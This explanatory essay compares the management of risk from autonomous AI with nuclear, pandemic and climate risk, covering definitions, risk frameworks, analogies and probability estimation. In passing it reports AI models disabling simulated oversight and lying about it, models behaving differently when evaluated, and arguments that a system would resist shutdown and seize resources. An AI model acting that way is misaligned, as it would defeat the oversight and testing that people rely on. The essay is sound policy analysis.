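# Managing existential risk from autonomous AI alongside nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

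## What has to be managed: the four risks and the frameworks that exist

Existential risk management means finding, estimating and reducing dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it. Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are its older subjects, and each has its own experts, institutions and treaties. Artificial intelligence is the newest, and companies and governments are now writing procedures for the possibility that AI systems escape human control. They can learn from fields with decades of practice at managing very large dangers.

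In *Planet in Peril*, a historian's survey of the four risks, Bess (2022) finds that their sources have much in common. Fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and AI all bring large benefits. All are hard to control technically and harder still to govern, because rivals race to acquire them and fear what happens if someone else gets there first. The comparison is convincing at this general level, but it does not show which tools from one field will work in another. Answering that requires a closer look at the terms and the existing institutions.

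### Catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale, from which recovery may be possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that could never fall is an example of such a loss, because humanity would survive but lose most of what it might have become.

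American law defines existential risk more narrowly. In 2022, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with bipartisan support. Its definitions are now in the U.S. Code, under *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". A permanent dictatorship would therefore count as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. This distinction matters especially for AI, because some of the futures that worry researchers leave humanity alive but powerless.

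The Act also lists examples of these threats: supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt and serious climate change, and intentional or accidental harm from emerging technologies. It does not name AI, though AI plainly fits the last category. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including the Treasury and NASA, and report to Congress every ten years. The research organisation RAND wrote the first assessment, published in 2024.

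Each of the four risks can produce a global catastrophe that stops short of extinction:

- The influenza of 1918–20 killed 50 million people by Bess's figure, far more than the First World War, and the world's population recovered.
- A nuclear war could destroy much of one continent and wreck trade and harvests on the others, while states elsewhere went on functioning.
- The United Nations Environment Programme expects 2.8°C of warming this century on present policies, according to Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. Warming of that size would do harm in every region, but extinction would take a good deal more.
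- An AI system that copied itself across the world's data centres might force governments to switch off much of the internet for months before they got rid of it.

Bess sorts such outcomes into five levels: local disaster, cataclysm across part of a continent, a return to the Stone Age, human extinction, and the death of all life. The two definitions are hardest to keep apart at the third level, because the classification depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. He thinks AI and synthetic biology would probably not go beyond the fourth level, whereas nuclear war or severe climate change might make the planet uninhabitable for most life. This ranking is based on the worst conceivable outcome and doesn't include probabilities, so it gives little guidance on which risk deserves the most attention.

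### Autonomous AI and loss of control

Autonomous AI means an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world without a person approving each step. An example is a programming agent that works on a task all day, writing and running code, reading the error messages and handing parts of the job to other agents, before it delivers a result. A chatbot that only answers one question at a time is not autonomous in this sense.

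Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. Official wordings vary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If a model ignored a shutdown command and a technician then cut its power, the European wording would arguably cover the episode, but the international report's wording would not, because the technician regained control easily. *The Loss of Control Playbook*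 (2025), a research report, found no common and usable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

Even under the strict definition, loss of control is not the same as extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that where people cannot regain control, the results would vary in severity, from dystopian futures to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would be locked in indefinitely. Under the wide definition of existential risk, a permanent loss of that kind is existential whether or not anyone dies. The "extremely costly" cases belong with the global catastrophes.

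Misuse is a different risk from loss of control. Bengio and colleagues divide AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment, and they class loss of control as a malfunction. When a criminal gets an AI system to help design a pathogen, the system does what its user asked, and the defence is to refuse such requests and catch such people. In the usual loss-of-control scenario, the system is misaligned, meaning its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. This can happen without malice. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training had rewarded reaching that spot as much as collecting the coin, because the two had always happened together.

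Misuse and loss of control can overlap. If a person deliberately instructed a system to escape all control, the episode would begin as misuse and become loss of control once that person could no longer stop it. Loss of control can also be slow and passive, when people hand over so many decisions that their control erodes without any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight.

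For the active kind, they name three conditions: the system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud computing lacks the opportunity, even if it meets the first two conditions. These distinctions are useful for building a framework because each condition is a separate place to intervene.

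Experts disagree about how likely the three are to coincide. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The laboratory evidence is suggestive but limited. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents still could not operate for long enough to make loss of control possible. They also reported that how long agents can work on their own had doubled every seven months on average since 2019, so their judgement may soon be out of date.

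### The general risk management cycle

A risk management framework is a set procedure for identifying, estimating, judging, reducing and monitoring a risk, with named people responsible. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), offers a general version for organisations of any size or sector. It is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it, and ISO now lists it for revision.

Under ISO's standard, an organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria by which it will judge a risk. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious each possibility is, evaluates the results against the criteria, and treats the risks that fail to meet them. Afterwards it monitors and reviews the risks, returning to earlier steps when conditions change. It communicates and keeps records throughout.

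In a hypothetical example of the steps, a company wants to let an AI agent manage its clients' databases and decides beforehand to accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a wrongful mass deletion.

| Step | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Identify | It notes that the agent could delete a client's records by mistake |
| Analyse | It estimates the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Evaluate | It compares this with its limit and finds the risk ten times too high |
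| Treat | It requires a person to approve every deletion and expects that person to stop 95 wrongful ones in 100, which leaves 1 in 20,000 |
| Monitor | It finds that the tired approver stops only 80 in 100, so the real figure is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit, and the cycle starts again |

The company could do this simple arithmetic only because it had an estimate and a limit, and both are hard to obtain for loss of control on a world scale.

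The standards define "risk" in two ways. In ISO 31000 it is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. A companion guide on safety defines it more narrowly, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the ISO 31000 stages but uses the narrower definition. It therefore replaces "treatment" with "mitigation" and leaves out options such as transferring a risk or simply accepting it. That seems right for catastrophes, since insurance, for example, could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

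Two assumptions in the cycle also fit poorly with risks of this size. The first is that some organisation owns the risk. A reactor operator does, and an AI developer does up to a point, but no one owns climate risk. The second is that monitoring one round will improve the next, but there is no next round after an existential catastrophe. Managers have to learn from near misses, tests and smaller accidents instead, and hope that these resemble the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

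### What manages each risk now

Two largely separate systems manage nuclear risk. The first restrains weapons, mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 member states according to Dawn's *Global nuclear arms control to stay under pressure in 2026*. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed in the same way. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals, lapsed in February 2026. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and each country keeps roughly 4,000 warheads. The second system prevents reactor accidents. National regulators license and inspect each plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety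 standards. Reactor operators already want to avoid accidents, so this system mostly has to help them, whereas the first has to bind adversaries that want their weapons to work. A proposal to manage AI "like nuclear" therefore needs to specify which system it would follow.

Pandemics have three possible sources, each governed differently. A pathogen can jump from animals to people, in which case health ministries and the World Health Organization (WHO) lead the response. It can escape from a laboratory by accident, a risk that national biosafety rules address. Or someone can release it on purpose, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids, though the convention has no inspectorate. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, but they left out the annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines and treatments developed from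 them. The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports that African countries in particular want assured access to products made with their data, while European countries with large drug industries warn that compulsory sharing would stifle research. In November 2026 governments still aimed to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

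Climate change is managed through scientific assessment and national pledges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews the research, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target. Governments meet every year to compare progress and press one another to do more. The 2026 meeting, COP31 in Antalya, closed without an overarching agreement, the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009 by Vasilopoulos's account. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the final draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C and conceded that temperatures would exceed it. The draft omitted any commitment to move away from fossil fuels, and the European Union refused to accept that omission. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) records that delegates still adopted a number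 of separate decisions, and the national pledges stand whether or not a summit succeeds.

Of the four risks, AI has the newest and most voluntary arrangements. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, developers state which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Law is beginning to address the risk too. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites California's Senate Bill 53, which counts loss of control among the critical incidents that developers must identify and report, and the European Code of Practice, which classes it as a systemic risk to assess and mitigate. None of these arrangements is equivalent to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a reactor licence. Ziosi and colleagues add that most standards for AI risk management predate general-purpose systems, and that newer safety practices often fit poorly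 with established risk management. The ten years between assessments under the American Act are a further difficulty. If the seven-month doubling continued, which is uncertain, that period would contain 17 doublings.

### Three ways to position AI among the others

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement doesn't mention climate change, although the American Act of the previous year had listed its sudden and severe forms. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the statement doesn't deny that climate change is a risk on this scale. The omission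 still influences how readers think about AI, because someone who compares AI to nuclear war will look for different remedies from someone who compares it to carbon emissions.

"Alongside" can mean several things. Read most plainly, the statement calls for attention and money for AI risk, which then competes with the other risks and with more ordinary harms. TechTarget reported the objection that society should first deal with the bias that AI systems already show. Answering that objection requires some idea of how much good additional effort would do on each problem, which the statement doesn't provide.

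Positioning can also mean borrowing methods. Ziosi and colleagues point to recent proposals that adapt techniques from nuclear power and aviation to the most advanced AI systems. An engineer can do this without any opinion on whether AI risk should get more money than pandemic risk. But the technique's assumptions must still hold for AI, for instance that the people using it know the main ways their system can fail.

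The most ambitious sense is a single system for all hazards, which Bess advocates. He argues that sensible policies on all four technologies fail because of rivalry between states, and that the remedy is a common framework of global cooperation and collective security, built in small steps over a century. Events in 2026 fit his diagnosis. New START is gone, the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference deadlocked, the pandemic annex is late and the climate summit ended without a deal. There is less evidence that his remedy is achievable. Governments that could not agree on a sentence about fossil fuels are unlikely to agree soon on one authority for fossil fuels, warheads, pathogens and AI, and Bess himself accepts that institutions in 2150 may be much the same as today's. One country already has a more modest version. Its 2022 Act brings the assessment of very different threats together but leaves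 the management of each threat to the departments already responsible for it.

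## Comparing autonomous AI with the other three risks, feature by feature

A protective measure works because of particular features of the danger it addresses. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and sit in known places. Quarantine works because most dangerous germs have to pass from one person to another. Anyone adapting such a measure for AI needs to know which feature it depends on and whether AI has that feature.

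*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly describes six catastrophic AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person or an AI causes it, and then matches measures to them. For example, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. This matching also works across all four risks. In the table, the nuclear column covers war and the AI column covers loss of control, because reactor accidents and AI misuse have different features.

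### Eight features of the four risks

| Feature | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Climate change | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard plan and adapt? | Warheads don't, but the governments that own them do | Pathogens evolve without planning; an attacker can plan | No | Possibly, and more so as systems improve |
| Speed of onset | Minutes to days | Weeks to months | Decades | Disputed: days to decades |
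| Warning signs | Political crises, raised alert levels | Unusual illness, new genetic sequences in waste water | Measured temperatures and gas concentrations | Test results and small incidents, both hard to interpret |
| Past events to learn from | Two bombings in 1945, several near misses | Many pandemics | Warming so far, and ancient climates | Tests and smaller incidents, but no catastrophe |
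| Reversibility | None after launch; states can cut arsenals beforehand | Outbreaks end, at the cost of many lives | Very slow, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Easy for a contained system, perhaps impossible for one that has spread |
| Who controls the source | Nine governments | Nobody for natural outbreaks; laboratories for escapes | Billions of people and some very large companies | A few leading companies, and anyone who holds a released model |
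| Benefits of the risky activity | Deterrence, for the states that have weapons | Vaccines and knowledge, from research on pathogens | Cheap energy | Gains in science and much of the economy |
| Physical traceability | High: the material is rare and radioactive | Low: a tiny sample can multiply | High: fuel and gases are measurable | Mixed: chips are traceable, copied software barely |

An AI system's ability to plan and adapt affects every safety test it is given. A river behaves the same whether or not engineers are inspecting the flood wall, but some AI models behave differently during evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, describes this as a growing phenomenon. Suppose a test catches 90 out of 100 dangerous systems when they behave naturally. If half of the systems recognised the test and behaved well, it would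 catch only 45, and the other 55 would pass and go into use. Nuclear strategy offers some lessons because military planners have long dealt with opponents who adapt, but they don't build those opponents or depend on them for everyday work, as people do with AI.

Speed and warning signs determine how much people can still do once prevention has failed. After a missile launch there is almost no time, so nearly all the useful work has to be done beforehand. A pandemic leaves weeks to respond. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk on how the four risks have changed, the philosopher Toby Ord describes genetic sequencing that could spot a new pathogen in waste water or airport air before anyone has symptoms. He also says that national unity during Covid-19 lasted a few months before people split along the usual political lines, and that Britain and the United States afterwards spent disappointingly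 little on preparing for the next pandemic. Even an unmistakable warning may not produce action, and the warnings about AI are easier to dispute. A model can solve a hard problem once and then fail at a similar one, which makes it difficult to tell whether a test result reflects a dangerous ability or luck.

Past events matter most for estimating probabilities. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord suggests that reliably estimating a 1% chance might take a thousand trials in which the event happens about ten times. No existential risk has a record like this. Pandemics come closest to having a useful one, because small and large outbreaks follow the same biology. It is much less clear how closely an AI agent's misbehaviour in a test resembles a real loss of control.

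Whether an agreement can be enforced depends on who controls the source of the risk and whether it can be physically traced. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread quickly and cheaply once someone releases their weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, considers this speed the key difference between the two technologies. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies on other people's. Pathogens are also hard to trace. According to Ord, years after Covid-19 began, credible investigations were still about evenly split on whether it had escaped from a laboratory. Autonomous AI currently lies between nuclear weapons and climate change, because few companies can build the strongest systems but each public release increases the number of people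 who control a source of risk.

The benefits of an activity affect how much risk a society will accept and how strongly people will resist limits. A country can, to a degree, have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons. AI's useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate, because an agent that can run a long research project without help could also carry out a long plan that nobody wanted.

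### State risk and transition risk

A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts, while a transition risk arises once, during the change from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Each additional year without a defence against asteroids adds to the chance of a collision.

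If nuclear war had a 0.5% chance of breaking out each year, the chance would be about 5% over ten years and about 22% over fifty, so it would be better to reduce the risk early. By contrast, a transition risk of 5% would be 5% whether the transition took two years or twenty, unless people used the extra time to proceed more carefully. For this reason, the EA Forum entry makes no general presumption for or against delay in such cases.

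Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as the arsenals exist. Natural pandemics are too, for as long as people travel and live close to animals. Laboratories add an ongoing risk of accidents, which rises when new techniques make dangerous work easier. Climate change fits neither description well. Each year of emissions adds to the danger, as with a state risk, but the danger would persist after emissions stopped.

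The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest transition risk. This is right if people build very capable systems once, find a reliable way to control them, and are safe afterwards. Nuclear weapons give reason for doubt, because their invention was also a transition and it left behind a state risk that has lasted eighty years. If thousands of dangerous AI systems ran permanently and any of them could escape in any year, AI would be a state risk as well. The economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) treats the two kinds of risk separately, so it doesn't have to classify each technology as only one kind.

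The classification affects the case for delaying AI. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, that building very advanced AI carries a one-off chance of 5%, and that the AI would then remove the other dangers. Waiting ten years would add about a 1% chance of catastrophe from those dangers, so delay would improve the odds of survival only if people used the time to reduce the risk from AI to below about 4%. If AI would leave the other dangers as they are, waiting would not add to the risk from them, and any reduction in the risk from AI would improve the odds. Much of the disagreement about delay depends on which assumption people make.

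### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophe

The AI column covers a wide range of speeds because people have two different catastrophes in mind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls them decisive and accumulative. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large, and is usually caused by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at most intellectual tasks. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips seizes resources and removes the people who might switch it off.

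In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until a trigger causes a permanent collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, years of AI-generated falsehoods, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and lost jobs have weakened institutions and trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response because they are struggling with crises and broken infrastructure at home, and regional conflicts grow into wars, all without any single AI system taking over.

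In the decisive case, a single system that can reach almost every sector causes the harm, and each gain makes the next one easier. In the accumulative case, many systems do local damage that spreads between particular sectors and compounds.

This second pattern resembles climate change, where damage builds up from billions of acts, such as car journeys, that each do no measurable harm. The effects arrive late and may speed up past a threshold. Nuclear war, by contrast, can begin with one leader's decision. Kasirzadeh also likens the accumulative path to the gradual build-up of nuclear arsenals, but not to nuclear war itself. She recommends central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive catastrophes. For accumulative ones, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share data, as financial regulators do.

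The risks of autonomous AI resemble climate change, but they are harder to measure as a whole. Carbon dioxide from every source mixes in one atmosphere, where scientists can measure its concentration, whereas distrust, unemployment and insecure software have no common unit. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that such effects are too complex to track by arguing that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulation. This gives researchers a direction, but regulators don't yet have a way to measure the combined effects.

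She also answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, saying that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But the world recovered from Covid-19, and the trigger in her own scenario is a very large attack. Her argument is stronger for a global catastrophe than for an existential one, but it is still a good reason not to design a framework solely around a sudden takeover.

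### Lessons from biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids

Whether governments act on a risk depends on much besides its technical features. Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022) also examined the politics in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*. Their institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), explains what they learned from each case.

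Biotechnology, like AI, is risky and has many good uses. Scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombining DNA, and scientists still argue over gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or deadly. Both debates suggest how disputes over risky AI research might go. The first race to build nuclear weapons shows how major powers may behave when a technology has great military value. The fossil fuel industry's attempts to play down the danger of global warming show what profitable companies may do. Asteroid risk is instructive because policymakers once found it faintly comic and later learned to take it seriously, though asteroids share almost none of AI's features, since they don't adapt and nobody profits from them.

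Baum and colleagues drew four general lessons:

- The extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act.
- People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings shape how they see a risk, especially when its size is uncertain.
- Success often depends on the support of those who stand to lose from the remedy.
- Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.

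Since these lessons are about people, they carry over to AI more easily than an inspection technique would. The lesson about those who stand to lose is the most useful for designing a framework. Much of the burden of strict limits would fall on AI developers, who also have most of the knowledge needed to write them. A framework that needs their cooperation should offer them something in return, such as an assurance that competitors face the same limits. The lesson about severity is a caution to advocates, who often put most of their effort into explaining how bad the worst case would be.

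### What the nuclear analogy can supply

The comparison with nuclear risk is especially common. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that use it. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works, then followed up their references. She included only works that focused on AI risk or governance, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. She left out proposals that only extended existing treaties to military AI.

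The works deal with four problem areas. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists foresaw the bomb and tried to control it. Others borrow ideas about international security and strategy. A third group proposes international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The newest group draws on reactor safety for ideas about domestic AI regulation, and Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic.

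Her main finding is that much of this work doesn't need AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike, because the analogy has uses other than supplying a template:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any state from racing to superintelligence alone.
- It supplies warnings. In Ord's history of the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies got through even wartime secrecy. He concludes that developers shouldn't postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them a long lead at the end.
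- It makes bolder options discussable. In the 1940s serious people proposed international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activity, so a similar proposal for AI chips isn't absurd on its face.

Critics of the nuclear analogy say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. In Hatz's summary, they object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. They also object that experts disagree about the risks and that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably. These objections are strong against copying a nuclear institution whole, but they vary in strength against looser uses of the analogy.

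Deterrence, a concept borrowed from nuclear strategy, can be hard to apply to AI. Mutual assured destruction relied on each side being able to detect an attack and identify who launched it. The AI version requires rivals to notice that a state is approaching superintelligence, and progress in software is hard to observe. The concept is still useful for identifying exactly what a state would have to be able to observe.

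A past case used as a warning must also resemble AI in some way, though the resemblance is often political. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a country that is behind in AI could easily react the same way to a similar offer. The difference between software and uranium hardly affects that lesson. A past case used as a precedent for a bold proposal needs the least similarity, but it is also weak evidence, since the radical plans of the 1940s failed.

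Hatz is therefore right that a list of differences can't settle whether an analogy is useful. But each use of an analogy still depends on the two risks being alike in one particular respect, and the table is a quick way to check whether they are. Hatz selected works by scholars who had already found nuclear lessons worth recommending, so her review shows how scholars use the analogy but can't show how often it has misled them.

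### Three views of AI and the models they suggest

People also choose different analogies because they expect different things from AI. The Federation of American Scientists sorts the debate into three views but notes that many people hold parts of more than one.

On the mirage view, AI is a limited technology that people have greatly overestimated. Companies can game benchmarks, polished demonstrations hide failures, and investors have reasons to believe grand claims. The historical parallels are cryptocurrencies and the earlier "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises. The main dangers are fraud, a financial bubble, reliance on systems that don't yet work, and distant risks distracting officials from present harms. The natural models for managing these dangers are consumer protection and financial regulation, rather than any of the three older catastrophic risks. The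 length of time agents can work unaided is growing rapidly, which counts against the prediction that today's limits will last, but a useful technology can still attract a bubble.

The normal technology view treats AI as powerful and manageable, much like electricity. Electricity raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it, and on this view AI will likewise take decades to have its full effect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI will have a large impact but reject treating it as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". In later work on the reliability of AI agents, they and their colleagues found that rising accuracy on standard tests can hide slower progress in consistency and predictability.

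An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time. An organisation would be unwise to let such an agent work unsupervised, which slows adoption. But raising the figure for each step to 99.9% would lift the success rate to about 90%. A modest technical improvement could therefore suddenly expand what agents can do alone, which is one way the normal view could turn out to be wrong.

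The natural models for this view are established industry safety regimes, such as reactor licensing and aviation safety, which have long dealt with equipment that fails and operators who trust it too much. Supporters also worry that AI will give unskilled people dangerous abilities, and the closest model for that risk is biosecurity.

On the autonomous power view, AI systems may become independent actors within years. Supporters point to rapid progress in software engineering, which could speed up AI research itself. They also argue that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. They cite evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence and pandemics as precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum post, bases its argument on cases in which a more capable newcomer took over from weaker inhabitants, as humans did from physically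 stronger animals. The precedent is alarming but incomplete, because those animals didn't design the humans or test them first. On this view, nuclear non-proliferation and high-containment laboratories are the natural models, since both are meant to prevent something dangerous from spreading.

The Federation thinks supporters of all three views could back better testing, more openness about what models can do, and more technical expertise in government. They disagree about whether evidence will arrive in time. Regulators can learn from accidents and tighten the rules as they go if AI is a normal technology, but if it is on its way to autonomous power, the accident that shows this might be impossible to correct.

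### Two common errors

Each analogy fits some part of AI well, so it is easy to make the mistake of applying one to the whole. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology for its worst consequences, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with earlier waves of computing for its pattern of adoption, and treats the comparisons as compatible. Different parts of a risk framework also need different analogies. Advanced chips are somewhat like fissile material, since few firms can make them. Stolen weights are more like an escaped pathogen, because anyone who has them can make more copies. The slow erosion of institutions is more like carbon emissions. A government that relied only on the nuclear analogy might guard its data centres well but fail to notice that its officials had stopped checking their AI systems' decisions.

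The other error is to compare the severity of the risks and ignore their mechanisms. The 2023 statement on extinction set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war because of the scale of the harm, but knowing the scale of a risk helps little in deciding how to manage it. Suppose an asteroid and an AI system each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction this century. Astronomers could track the asteroid for years without affecting its orbit. The AI system might detect that it was being observed and change its behaviour, so a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety.

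## Estimating how likely each catastrophe is

People estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting past events, modelling a physical process, analysing how equipment fails, or asking informed people for their judgement. Of these methods, counting needs the most data and judgement the least. Past pandemics can be counted, but nobody has yet lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale, so estimates for AI rest almost entirely on argument and opinion. Similar percentages for two risks can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

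Counting past events works best for natural hazards. Geologists can count volcanic supereruptions, for example, by dating the deposits they left. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that Congress ordered, puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about one every 15,000 years.

### Pandemics: counting past outbreaks

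Forecasting researchers often define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 1918–20 influenza killed roughly 3%. The fourteenth-century Black Death may have passed the threshold.

Suppose only one pandemic in the past thousand years was large enough to count as a catastrophe. The simplest estimate is a 0.1% chance per year, or about 7% between now and 2100. But one event is a very small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the chance by 2100 runs from about 0.2% to about 34%. Researchers can narrow this range by including smaller outbreaks. They plot how often outbreaks of each size occur and extend the curve to sizes nobody has seen. This works only if the largest pandemics follow the same pattern as the small ones.

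The record also reflects conditions that have since changed. Medieval Europe had no vaccines, air travel or genetic engineering. Counting past pandemics is least useful for estimating the risk from laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens, which worry specialists most. Willis et al. find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for judging these other risks.

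### Climate change: modelling a physical process

Climate scientists understand the physics of rapid industrial warming, though they have no past cases to count. Their central quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, but could not exclude values above 5°C.

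Warming depends on the number of doublings, so the calculation is:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

The carbon dioxide concentration before industrialisation was 280 parts per million. Doubling it to 560 gives 3°C of warming if climate sensitivity is 3°C. At 700 parts per million, the same sensitivity gives about 4°C, and a sensitivity of 5°C gives 6.6°C. The dangerous outcomes come from high emissions, which depend on what governments and companies decide, combined with high sensitivity, which is a question for physics.

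Willis and colleagues put the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. The American Act called for an assessment of the next 30 years, which may partly explain the low figure, since warming lags behind emissions. They consider warming of 2°C likely, and think it would be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world.

Physical climate models mostly leave out how rising temperatures would lead to deaths and collapsed institutions. A probability distribution for climate sensitivity therefore doesn't give the probability of catastrophe, though people sometimes read it that way.

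### Reactor accidents: combining the chances of smaller failures

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. Engineers use it when the accident is rare but the individual failures happen often enough to study. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it.

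If a reactor pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10, the chance of a large radioactive release is one in a million per year. Analysts can calculate this even if no large release has ever been observed.

In 1975 the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team completed the first full study of this kind for American reactors. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 reviewers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the method was sound but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The following year a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had already identified small leaks and operator errors as major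 contributors to the risk, and the study was more useful for identifying these than for its overall estimate.

Multiplying the probabilities of individual failures gives the correct chance of them all happening only if the failures are independent. Two backup generators that each fail once in 100 times will both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, both will fail about once in 1,000 times. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the external power and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. A fault tree also covers only the failures that people thought to include, and this limitation matters more for AI than for a reactor whose design is fully documented.

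### Nuclear war: near misses and expert opinion

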